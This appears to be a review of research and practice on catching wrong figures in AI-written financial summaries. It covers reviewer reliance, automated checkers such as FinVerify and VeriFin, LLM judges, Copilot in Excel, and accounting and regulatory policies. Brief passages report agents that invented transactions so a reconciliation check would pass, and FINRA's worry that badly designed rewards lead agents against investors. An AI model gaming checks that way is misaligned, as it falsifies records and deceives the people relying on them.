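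The evidence is mixed on whether a long run of correct summaries makes reviewers careless. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then had them bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five.

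So people trusted the tool only slightly more when it had made fewer mistakes. If they had expected the same success rate in future, they could reasonably have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. They may have expected less because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. Paying to use a tool is also different from not checking its work, and the first three suggestions made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Neither study lasted for months, though a reviewer might use a reporting tool for that long.

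Reviewers can easily infer too much from a good record. If a reviewer thoroughly checks 20 papers and finds no errors, up to 14% of all such papers could still contain one (at 95% confidence). The reviewer would need to check about 300 papers without finding an error to show that the share is below 1%.

Lijo also presents a mathematical model in which a better drafter doesn't lead to fewer missed errors. The reviewer checks until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with it if it gets out. The model then gives these results:

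| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Cutting the drafter's error rate from 10% to 2% would save time but wouldn't make the final documents more accurate. Nobody has tested this prediction on people, and it assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate. If the reviewer overestimates the drafter's accuracy, more errors remain in the final documents.

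There is little direct evidence that plausible figures are harder to catch. The nearest comparison is proofreading, where Panko's 2016 review reports detection rates of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones. A wrong figure may be harder to notice than either, because a misspelled word usually looks wrong, while nothing about "$52 million" shows that Northfield's operating profit was really $60 million. But the comparison is limited, because a reviewer can check a figure against its source. With the table in front of them, Beck and colleagues' participants caught wrong digits more often than any other error. A plausible figure is probably most dangerous when the reviewer judges the summary only by whether it sounds right.

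Correct figures nearby might make a wrong one more believable, as they may have done in Bing's summary of Gap's results. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics* describes another possible case, in which four data visualization specialists discussed a dashboard about workers and retirees that one of them had built with Claude. The dashboard showed the "peak worker surplus" as a large number and dated it to 2008. The figure was wrong for 2008, and the surplus had actually peaked in 2001.

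The line chart on the same dashboard showed the right year, but none of the specialists noticed. They checked the subtraction only after someone asked about errors, and one of them spotted the wrong year later, while writing about the episode. The writer blames the attractive design for distracting them. That is plausible, but one case isn't enough to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the correct data around the number. No one seems to have run an experiment that varies only the neighboring figures.

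### Materiality thresholds

Accountants also let some errors pass on purpose. An error is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors usually turn this into an amount of money, often starting from 5% of profit before tax. The threshold lets them concentrate on material errors, because an audit of a large company might never end if they pursued every small one.

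The approach can fail with an AI-written summary. Suppose Northfield's reviewer sets the threshold at 5% of the $60 million operating profit, or $3 million. A summary that gives the profit as $58 million is only $2 million off, so the reviewer lets it pass. But if analysts had expected $59 million, the error makes a result that beat expectations look like one that missed them.

A reviewer may also use the threshold to decide which figures to check. If the summary gives operating expenses as $108 thousand instead of $108 million, the reviewer might skip the figure because the error puts it far below $3 million. A dollar threshold also doesn't show how large an error in a margin or growth rate is acceptable.

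These examples show what can happen if a reviewer considers only the size of an error. They don't show that materiality is a bad idea, because professional guidance tells auditors to consider an error's nature as well. There seems to be no experiment on how often reviewers of AI-written documents consider only size.

### Experts and familiar tasks

Online workers and students may be a poor guide to how finance professionals behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all involved experts doing tasks that fit their normal work. Among the studies that did find bias, those with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. The counts are approximate because the list of nine includes one study twice, but the pattern is clear.

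Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little reason to review recommendations properly, because they want to finish quickly and have no stake in the result. A finance director who signs a board paper has much more to lose.

Two other experiments support the idea that background matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the cadets followed it about 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers used AI labels to make decisions about tutoring. When the label was wrong, even the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the online workers.

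The spreadsheet experiments give less reason to trust expertise. Anderson's participants, all experienced developers, still missed most of the harder errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, because an expert may be willing to reject an AI's advice on a single question but still miss one wrong number among hundreds. Reviewing a board paper involves both tasks. No published experiment seems to have tested finance professionals on AI-written summaries with known errors.

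In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it. It missed 16 errors, all because it never looked at such a line. Telling the reviewer that the drafts were reliable therefore made it check less, but didn't make it ignore the evidence it found.

People may not do as well as Lijo's reviewer. Beck and colleagues' participants had the right table on every screen and still missed about a quarter of the figures taken from the wrong year or scope. The reviewer's task was easier in one respect, because its tool returned the exact line requested, while the participants had to pick the right row and column themselves.

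## Automated checks on figures: FinVerify and related systems

A program can check every figure in a document, while a busy reviewer might look up ten. But each type of automated check misses certain errors, so researchers have built systems that combine several. These systems work very well on filings with XBRL labels but much less well on ordinary text and tables.

### Four checks and what slips past them

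Northfield's figures show what each check can find:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number occur in the source? | An invented forecast of $530 million | Last year's operating profit of $52 million, given as this year's |
| Does code get the same result? | Growth of 25%, from a slip in dividing 80 by 400 | Growth of 16.7%, from correctly dividing 80 by 480 |
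| Do the company, item, period and unit match? | The $52 million | A gross margin of 12.5%, from dividing this year's operating profit by this year's revenue |
| Is the formula the right one? | The 16.7% and the 12.5% | "Earned $60 million from selling tools", when $15 million came from selling a warehouse |

The weakest check is to search the source data for the number. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked models about Indian mutual funds using data with ambiguous labels. GPT-4.1 took the number 84,955 from a field called "growth" and reported it as the net inflow of money, in crores of rupees (a crore is 10 million). The field held the change in the funds' assets, which also reflects market movements. The true inflow was 29,329 crore. A program that only searched for the number would have passed the answer, because 84,955 was in the data. An invented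 number can also pass by chance, because a long filing contains so many numbers that "12%" probably appears somewhere.

Recalculation is a job for ordinary code. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested automated checks on 1,000 known inconsistencies in company filings, such as a total that differs from the sum of its parts. Fixed checks without a language model gave both the reported and the expected value correctly in 86.7% of cases. Adding three agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this only to 87.7%. In a sample of 300 cases, removing the fixed checks cut the score of agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol from 83.3% to 23.3%. A rule engine had originally found the inconsistencies, which favored the fixed checks. The test included no correct filings, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

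Code still needs the right inputs and formula. Comparing labels can catch the "right number, wrong account" errors that *NumTrace* found, but only if the source has reliable labels.

### How FinVerify checks an answer

FinVerify, which Guan and colleagues published in November 2026, combines all four checks. It takes a question, an agent's answer and the source, then follows these steps:

1. A language model extracts the figures behind the answer. For each one it records the company, period, unit and scale, and copies a supporting quotation from the source.
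2. A program searches the source for each quotation. It discards any that isn't there or doesn't contain the figure.
3. Fixed rules determine which of five groups of checks apply.
4. Ordinary code runs those checks, using the company's XBRL data where it exists.
5. FinVerify accepts the answer if it passes every check that applies and rejects it if any check proves an error. Otherwise it abstains.

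Guan and colleagues trace one error from start to finish. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked for the chipmaker Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025, meaning cash and other assets that a company expects to use or turn into cash within a year. It answered $8,946 million. FinVerify's language model worked out a sum that would give this answer: 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102.

FinVerify rejected an answer that totaled Texas Instruments' current assets from four items and left out the fifth, inventory, at $4,804 million. All four numbers were in the filing, their periods and units matched, and the addition was correct, so a reviewer doing a tie-out could have ticked every one. FinVerify caught the omission because Texas Instruments had also filed a machine-readable list of the five items that make up its current assets. Including inventory brings the total to $13,750 million.

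The paper doesn't show how FinVerify would handle Caterpillar's segment share, which an agent gave as 19.1% instead of 17.5%. FinVerify could reject the 19.1% if its registry of standard formulas defined that ratio. Otherwise, the definition check wouldn't run, and the answer might pass because the inputs were real and the division was correct.

### What was wrong with 190 answers

Guan and colleagues designed the five groups of checks after studying 190 wrong answers:

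| Group | What the check asks | Errors in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Was the cited document public by the date in question? | 3 |
| Source | Do the figures appear in the evidence and match the company's XBRL data? | 145 |
| Comparability | Do the figures share a period, unit and company, and is the answer in the requested unit? | 8 |
| Accounting | Is the arithmetic right, and do the totals add up? | 2 |
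| Definition | Does the calculation use the right formula for the measure? | 32 |

Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning* page describes a benchmark in which agents query a database built from tables in 10-Ks. One agent reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The agent had used a table of total income before tax when it needed income from continuing operations, so repeating its calculation would have produced the same wrong percentage.

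Source errors made up 76% of the total, and only two answers had an arithmetic or sign error as their main fault. In one, an agent correctly calculated a change of −$6 million in Citibank's pension expense, then reported a $6 million increase.

The labels behind these counts are weak evidence. A single call to Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each category, and nobody checked the results. Each label also covers only the earliest mistake in an answer, so an arithmetic slip that followed a wrong lookup wouldn't count. Still, ordinary labeling mistakes are unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as 145 to two.

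The source category doesn't show how many figures the agents fabricated, because it covers missing evidence and wrong tables as well as unsupported numbers. Snorkel AI says that another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, grades the benchmark's answers for both correctness and completeness. So some of the 190 may contain only correct figures but leave something out.

An answer can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure. One agent reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, then called this the majority.

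### Precision and coverage

FinVerify checked all 357 answers in the set, including the 190 wrong ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69 | 65 | 33 | 167 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 135 | 34 | 190 |

*Precision* is the share of FinVerify's accepted answers that are right, which here is 69 out of 90, or 76.7%. *Coverage* is the share of all answers that the system either accepts or rejects, which here is 290 out of 357, or 81.2%.

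Guan and colleagues compared this with a *judge*, a language model asked whether each answer was correct. The judge accepted 275 answers, of which 155 were right, so its precision was 56.4%. Accepting every answer would have given a precision of 46.8%.

The 81.2% coverage figure includes rejections as well as acceptances, so people can't skip that share of the answers. FinVerify accepted only 90, leaving 267 for someone to examine. Of those 267, 98 were right, more than the 69 right answers it accepted. Nearly a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong, so a company couldn't safely publish them without review. The result may also overstate FinVerify's performance, since the researchers designed the checks around the same 190 errors.

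They also ran four tests on simpler questions:

| Test | Precision if all accepted | Judge's precision | FinVerify's precision | Right answers the judge accepted | Right answers FinVerify accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 93% | 41% |
| XBRLFiling | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 51% | 97% |
| FinanceBench | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 51% | 64% |
| FinQA | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 31% | 82% |
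| TAT-QA | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 38% | 93% |

On XBRLFiling, which uses tagged SEC filings, the judge's precision was almost as high as FinVerify's. The judge's main fault was rejecting 247 of the 501 correct answers, while FinVerify rejected 17.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and on three of the five tests it was given less evidence than FinVerify. For XBRLFiling, it received an excerpt with some figures removed, while FinVerify could also use the SEC filing. A stronger judge with the full filing might have done much better.

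### Why tagged filings help

FinQA and TAT-QA supply only a passage and a table for each question, without XBRL data. FinVerify accepted 49 of the 93 wrong numerical answers on FinQA and 43 of 54 on TAT-QA, but only one of 96 on XBRLFiling.

Suppose an agent gives Northfield's 2025 operating profit as $52 million, and the source is an ordinary table. The quotation passes because the source has the row "Operating profit 60 52", which contains 52. If the language model in the first step labels the 52 as a 2025 figure, the error may go undetected. The timing check won't catch it, because it tests only whether the document was already public. With XBRL data, a program could look up operating profit for 2025 and find 60.

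The tags also come with the company's own formulas, as in the Texas Instruments case, so neither the figure nor the formula depends on the model that wrote the answer.

XBRLFiling is an especially favorable test because its questions were built from those formulas. FinVerify could use a formula for 591 of the 600 answers. Summaries of earnings releases are harder to check because "adjusted" results like Gap's generally have no standard tag or formula.

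Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) created XBRLFiling to test VeriFin, an earlier system on which FinVerify builds. Like FinVerify, VeriFin uses a language model to interpret the question. It then takes the figures from XBRL data and the formula from a source other than the answer. Both teams tested their systems on the same 600 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. VeriFin accepted 455 of the 501 right answers and none of the wrong ones. FinVerify accepted 29 more right answers, but also one wrong answer.

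VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in tests on three question sets, each answered by six models. However, in two of the 18 combinations of question set and model, it accepted only ten answers, so its true precision there could be as low as 69%.

VeriFin's advantage over a judge depended on how many wrong answers the model gave. When Qwen3-30B answered the XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted 87 wrong answers. GPT-5.5 got at most three of the 600 questions wrong, and the judge accepted only one of those answers. VeriFin rejected all of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, but it also rejected 37 right ones, so more than 90% of its rejections were false alarms. If models keep improving and checkers don't, reviewers may start ignoring the checkers' rejections.

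Some of the false alarms came from misidentified periods. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. Even with correct arithmetic, such a check makes the same kind of mistake as a summary that takes a number from the wrong column. FinVerify has a similar weakness, because finding a quotation in the source doesn't confirm the period that the language model assigned to it. Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often this weakness caused a wrong verdict.

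### Language models as judges

A judge can accept a mislabeled figure for the same reason that the first model wrote it. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers about mutual funds, including 44 that put the wrong label on a real number. They varied what the judge received:

| What the judge received | Mislabeled figures it identified (of 44) | Acceptable answers it rejected (of 61) |
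|---|---|---|
| Data and the user's intended meaning | 17 | 15 |
| The same, plus a description of each data field | 40 | 23 |
| Data only | 23 | 15 |
| Data and field descriptions | 40 | 17 |

The field descriptions did for the judge much of what XBRL labels do for a program, but they didn't help with vague questions. For example, one fund returned 14.72% a year in the version sold directly to investors and 13.97% in the version sold through distributors, which has higher fees. An answer that gives one of these figures without naming the version is accurate but may mislead the user. When the judge had the descriptions but not the user's intended meaning, it passed 42 of 52 answers that relied on one meaning without stating it.

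Other judges produce far too many false positives. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) asked 14 models whether the numbers in financial statements from 43 large companies were consistent. Some statements contained a planted error. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the statements without one.

GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with the statement's figure of $35.0 billion for current assets. The simplified statement had left out the other items. A checker needs a full list of the parts to distinguish this from the Texas Instruments case, where the answer omitted an item. The instructions may also have been partly responsible, because they listed simple sums for the models to check.

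Panda's fixed rules raised no false alarms but found only about 53% of the planted errors. Doubling the rules from 15 to 30 caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. The added rules treated incomplete lists as complete, as GPT-4.1 had done.

Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors in its test with no false alarms, but some of the planted figures had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole numbers. After Panda rounded those figures, the model found 79% of the errors. This is some evidence that models, though not necessarily people, are more likely to miss a wrong figure when its format looks right.

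Using a second model also doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) warns that judges may approve wrong answers when they share training data or biases with the model that wrote them, and recommends comparing their scores with human ratings. In four of FinVerify's five tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the answers and judged them. It rejected so many correct answers in those tests that leniency toward its own work can't have been the main problem.

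### Documents without tags

Internal workbooks rarely have XBRL-style labels, and the private equity files that Ravnik and colleagues studied didn't share a standard format. To use a system like FinVerify on its own data, a company would have to define its items, periods and formulas in machine-readable form. VeriFin's registry contains 126 financial concepts and 59 measures, including 19 written specifically for FinanceBench. A company with its own definitions of "active customer" or "adjusted profit" would need to add those too.

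*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) instead works with ordinary text and tables. It splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, such as stated numbers, comparisons and calculations. For a calculation, it picks one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the table and recalculates the result. It then rewrites unsupported claims and cites the table cell that supports each new version.

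FinGround's detector found about 90% of the unsupported claims in a test set, but only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the correct figure. Reporting a $60 million operating profit as $58 million would be an error of that size. Rewriting introduced new errors into 4.1% of the claims tested.

In a four-week trial at one financial firm, 24 analysts strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph. Guo and colleagues report that cell citations let the analysts check a claim in seconds. The analysts also noticed 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculations. The trial had no comparison group, and the analysts probably overlooked other errors.

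When a system abstains, someone still has to check the answer. VeriFin's coverage of FinanceBench questions ranged from 49% to 82%, depending on which model had answered them. In several of the abstentions that Hall and colleagues reviewed, the source contained the necessary figures, but VeriFin couldn't match them to the items in the question. If the system names the missing item or formula when it abstains, the reviewer knows where to start.

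The researchers also tried sending VeriFin's findings back to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 40.5% of its rejected XBRLFiling answers on the first attempt, compared with 23.1% when it was only asked to try again. The two groups contained different answers, so the comparison is rough. The findings could also include the correct inputs and formula, which left the model little to work out.

None of these systems can verify that the source itself is true, so an expense that an agent invented to make a ledger balance can pass every check.

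## Rules and practices organisations have adopted

A company can prevent some wrong figures by not letting a language model calculate them. Microsoft gave this advice in August 2025, when it began testing a COPILOT function in Excel. A user typed a request into a cell, such as =COPILOT("Summarize this feedback", A2:A20), and the model's answer appeared there. On the support page *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft told users to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and to avoid the function for financial reporting.

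By June 2026, Microsoft was promoting Copilot in Excel for building valuations and closing the books. This newer product works differently from the earlier one, but Microsoft still warns against relying on it for financial decisions.

### From a function to an agent

*Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function* (Bastick, 2025), an article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes an early test that showed why the function needed a warning. Bastick gave it five products' first-year sales and growth rates and asked for a five-year forecast. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of less than 0.1% that few reviewers would notice. Every number in the final year was wrong. The worksheet contained only Bastick's request and the results, so there was no working to check.

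Microsoft also warned that results could change over time even if the request and the data stayed the same, because it would keep updating the model. A manager who reopened a forecast in March might find different numbers from the ones the board saw in January. In Forvis Mazars' *How to Use the Excel Copilot Function* (2025), Ben Kwan, who audits spreadsheet-based financial models at the accounting firm, questioned whether banks and other users could trust calculations whose logic they couldn't see. Such audits depend on tracing every calculation.

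Microsoft withdrew the COPILOT function on September 14, 2026. According to the current version of Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, old results stay in a workbook as stored values until their cells recalculate, when the cells show an error code instead. An old workbook could therefore still display a figure like 22,517 that no one can reproduce.

The agent that Microsoft now promotes usually writes formulas instead of answers. Suppose Northfield's revenue for 2025 is in cell B2 and its revenue for 2024 is in C2, and a user asks for the growth rate:

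| What the cell contains | What it displays | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| A COPILOT request | 16.7% | The request, but not the calculation |
| =(B2-C2)/B2 | 16.7% | The formula divides by the wrong year's revenue |
| =(B2-C2)/C2 | 20.0% | The formula is right |

An agent can write either formula, so the change doesn't prevent every miscalculated figure. But Excel does the division, so the result is the same each time and the reviewer can see how it was calculated.

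tmobrien (2025), in *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, a Microsoft blog post, explains that the agent writes small tests before it acts, because many spreadsheet errors are "silent": the formula returns a value and nothing looks wrong. The post reports that this approach raised accuracy by double digits in Microsoft's own evaluations, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of the formulas.

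Microsoft's Agent Mode, now called editing with Copilot, completed 57.2% of the 912 tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a public test of spreadsheet work. That score is out of date. In 2026, GPT for Work reported 92.5% for its own Excel tool in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*.

Some answers, though, come without a formula. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes an edit mode, a plan mode and a chat mode that analyzes a workbook without changing it. A figure in a chat reply may have no corresponding cell in the workbook, and someone who pastes it into a board paper faces much the same problem as a user of the old function.

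### Whether Microsoft's warning still stands

Microsoft explicitly advised against using the function for calculation but gives no equivalent advice for the agent. In its FAQ *What is Copilot in Excel?*, the company now advises users to avoid Copilot "for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, legal, or medical topics" and tells them to review and verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it.

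Building a valuation isn't the same as deciding to buy a company, so the advice and the promotion can partly coexist. The sample request that Microsoft labels "Close the books" is also more modest than its name. It asks Copilot to compare last quarter's results with the plan, explain the largest differences and draft a summary. That is analysis of recorded figures, not the recording and reconciling that went wrong in AccountingBench. (Microsoft does, however, also list closing the books among the processes that a team can teach Copilot through written instructions.)

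Another sample request, which asks Copilot to evaluate and rank possible acquisitions and "recommend the strongest opportunities", is harder to reconcile with the warning. A user who follows the support page would have to ignore that recommendation or redo much of the work behind it.

Microsoft has added features that make such checking easier. Copilot can outline which cells and assumptions it plans to change before it starts, and Excel's list of changes now shows which edits Copilot made. Connectors bring in data from providers such as FactSet and S&P Global, which should reduce the need to guess a missing figure. None of these features confirms that a figure is labelled correctly.

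### Policies at accounting firms

Accounting firms have mostly responded with rules for their staff. In *False info, real problems*, an article in the trade publication Accounting Today, Gaetano (2026) reports that accountants tend to treat hallucinations more as a governance problem than a technical one, and consider human review essential. In a companion article, Gaetano writes that the problem is not yet under control even at the world's largest firms.

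KPMG offers the clearest comparison between a stated policy and what happened. In 2024 Aisha Tahirkheli, a managing director at the firm, said that people were involved at every stage of its use of AI. All professionals had to take training on the firm's "Trusted AI" policy, and a council provided further oversight, according to the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA. When KPMG withdrew its report on AI agents in June 2026, it said it expected staff to follow its guidelines, including "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", according to The Register's *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*.

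KPMG required source checks, but a report with dozens of faulty citations still came out. KPMG's statement doesn't make clear whether staff skipped the checks or made them and missed the errors. A firm can fix skipped checks by enforcing its policy, but it needs a better procedure if diligent reviewers missed the errors. One failure also doesn't show how often staff follow the policy, since outsiders can't count the drafts that reviewers corrected.

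Disclosure to clients has a similar gap. Deloitte named the AI system it had used for its Australian report only in the revised version, dated September 26, 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The client had already received the faulty version. Earlier disclosure wouldn't have removed the invented sources, but it might have prompted someone to look them up.

A reviewer should be able to catch some errors without any sources. In its summary, EY Canada's report on loyalty schemes put the whole global market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of that unused. AB magazine, published by the accountants' body ACCA, points out that later pages put the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. It looks as though the figure for the whole market was misattributed to the unused points. A rule that someone must compare each repeated figure across the document would probably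 have caught the error.

Surveys of investment firms suggest that worry about AI has grown faster than written policy. In one survey, 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up from 57% in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). A month later, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms had clear policies on human oversight. Accounting firms may be better prepared, since their work involves checking figures.

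Accountants can also have duties of their own. In *When AI gets it wrong* (2025), the law firm Kingsley Napley highlights new provisions on technology in ICAEW's Code of Ethics. The code applies to ICAEW's members, who can face discipline for breaking it even if their employer has no AI policy.

### Existing rules for financial firms and auditors

Financial regulators have largely applied their existing rules to AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its latest annual oversight report, published in December 2025 (FINRA, 2025). *GenAI* explains that FINRA's rules on supervision, record-keeping, communications and fair dealing apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, so a firm can't excuse a wrong figure in a client document by blaming the model.

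FINRA found that its member firms' most common use of generative AI was summarizing documents and extracting information from them. It says firms "may want to consider" testing a system's accuracy, storing requests and answers, recording which model version they used and having people review the output. These specific suggestions are not binding, and FINRA doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or how many figures a reviewer should check.

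It also raises concerns about agents, including that their many steps can be hard to trace and that a badly designed reward could lead them to act against investors' interests. The agents that invented transactions to pass a reconciliation check are a close example of the second.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets binding standards for audits of US-listed companies, and these make the partner in charge responsible for the audit. PCAOB staff published a short paper in July 2024 on how audit firms were using generative AI, but it created no new requirements.

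The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in June 2025 that added no requirements to its binding auditing standards. The council also reported that the six largest audit firms generally weren't measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would make the boards and senior managers of financial institutions responsible for overseeing AI risks. The authority's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risks.

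An audit covers a company's accounts, and US law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Neither the audit nor the certification extends to every slide that managers show a board, so the company's own policy usually determines who is responsible for a wrong figure in those slides.

### COSO's guidance on internal control

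The most detailed guidance for such policies comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. It released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance is voluntary, but many US-listed companies use COSO's general framework for their legally required assessments of controls over financial reporting.

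COSO advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. It says how much humans check should depend on how much damage an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to detect. Each AI tool should have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for the results. COSO also advises companies to ask whether they need generative AI at all, since ordinary software is sometimes more reliable.

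Under COSO's definition, management *relies* on AI when it uses an AI system's output as evidence that a control over financial reporting works. Suppose a model matches journal entries to invoices. If a manager approves the matches after seeing only the model's output, the company is relying on it and should record the prompt, settings and model version, justify any sampling and keep enough evidence for an auditor. If a person repeats the matching on "all or a sample of items", COSO doesn't count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence.

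The words "or a sample" weaken COSO's distinction between cases with and without reliance on the model. If a reviewer repeats 20 of 200 matches, the other 180 depend entirely on the model, yet COSO would classify this as a case without reliance. As with spot checks on a board paper, finding no errors in the sample doesn't show that the rest is right.

COSO suggests using confidence scores to decide which items a person should see. In its example, an agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Suppose a company tries this on 1,000 past matches with known answers:

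| Confidence | Matches | Wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 900 | 9 | The agent posts them |
| Below the threshold | 100 | 20 | A person reviews them |

A reviewer who checks 100 matches, a tenth of the total, can catch 20 of the 29 errors, while the other nine enter the ledger. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, those 100 matches would contain only about three errors. A new model version can change how the scores relate to accuracy, so COSO recommends sampling again after any change to the threshold and monitoring the model's behavior.

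In one of COSO's cases, a model recorded expected expenses each month based on past invoices, but it stopped recording one expense when the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills. COSO gives no amounts, but if the service cost $10,000 a month, expenses would be $10,000 too low in each month without a bill. As with the tenancies missing from the rent table, a tie-out would not reveal the omission. The team noticed it only when they compared the month's results with their expectations, and it still contributed to an adjustment the following month.

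COSO says its methods reflect emerging industry practice. That is a reason to consider them, but it isn't evidence that they reduce errors.

### What each control can catch

The table combines the practices above with the evidence on reviewers and automated checks. "Apparently not" means that no one seems to have published a test of the control on AI-written financial summaries.

| Control | What it does | Wrong figures it can catch | Main cost | Has anyone measured its effect? |
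|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas or code for all calculations | Keeps the model from doing sums in text | Prevents slips in arithmetic, but not wrong formulas or inputs | Setting up the workbook | Partly; Microsoft reports gains from formulas and tests together |
| A source for every figure | Links each figure to a cell or passage | Fabricated; misattributed if the reviewer reads the labels | Reviewers' time | One four-week trial, without a comparison group |
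| Full check by a person | Traces or recalculates every figure | All three kinds, but not every case | Hours for a long document | Yes, on a similar task: people caught 31% to 82% of errors, depending on type |
| Automated checker | Compares figures, labels and formulas with the source | All three kinds, especially with XBRL labels | Setup and false alarms | Yes; 77% to 99.8% of the answers FinVerify accepted were right |
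| Review by a second model | Looks for errors in the first model's work | All three kinds, but the models may share mistakes | Usage fees and false alarms | Yes, with very mixed results |
| Confidence threshold | Sends doubtful items to a person | Any kind, if low confidence goes with errors | Testing it again after changes | Apparently not |
| Comparison with expected results | Flags unusual changes and gaps | Large errors and omissions | Investigating harmless differences | Apparently not |
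| Records of prompts and model versions | Help people trace an error's cause | None directly | Storage and data protection | Apparently not |
| Disclosure of AI use | Warns the reader | None directly | Possible loss of clients' trust | Apparently not |
| Sign-off by a named person | Makes someone responsible | None, unless that person checks | The signer's time | Apparently not, apart from the effect of checking |

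The easiest controls to adopt, such as disclosure and sign-off, do not detect fabricated numbers by themselves. The better-tested controls take more work, and they were tested on tasks that differ from a company's own. FinVerify's 99.8% result, for example, is for filings with XBRL labels.

A company can choose controls sensibly without testing every one. If its summaries mostly repeat figures from one ledger, it should compare periods and units before buying a second model to review the prose. If analysts ask for forecasts that the source may not contain, the form they use should let the model answer "not stated". Both changes are inexpensive, but someone has to define the labels and keep them current.

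### Sign-off and blame

Human sign-off is useful partly because the reviewer may have information that the model lacked. A finance director, for example, may know that $15 million of Northfield's profit came from selling a warehouse. A reviewer can also hold back a paper or question the staff who supplied the data. Unlike software, they can be held responsible for a wrong figure, which gives them a reason to look for errors.

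Checking a document before it goes out can also save its recipients work. If one person checks a board paper carefully, ten directors don't each have to discover its problems. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites research in which employees estimated that each piece of low-quality work they received took almost two hours to deal with, though such work doesn't always contain wrong figures.

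The argument against sign-off is that companies often require a signature without allowing time to check the figures. At three minutes a figure, checking 60 figures takes three hours. If the model saved an analyst four hours of drafting, a full check reduces that saving to one hour. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* that accountants are losing some of the time AI saves them to verifying its output.

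A manager who wants to keep all four hours saved can ask for a quick review instead, but this moves the risk to the reviewer without reducing it. If nobody finds an error, the arrangement looks efficient. If somebody does, the company can blame the employee who signed, even though that person never had the three hours a full review takes.

Experience makes it harder to review AI-written documents quickly and well. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that the parts needing scrutiny are hard to find because the output "looks excellent everywhere". Reviewers used to spotting rough or hesitant work don't get those cues. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, an internal auditor's comment on the recent consultancy cases, points out that in some of them people reviewed the work and still failed to notice that sources didn't exist.

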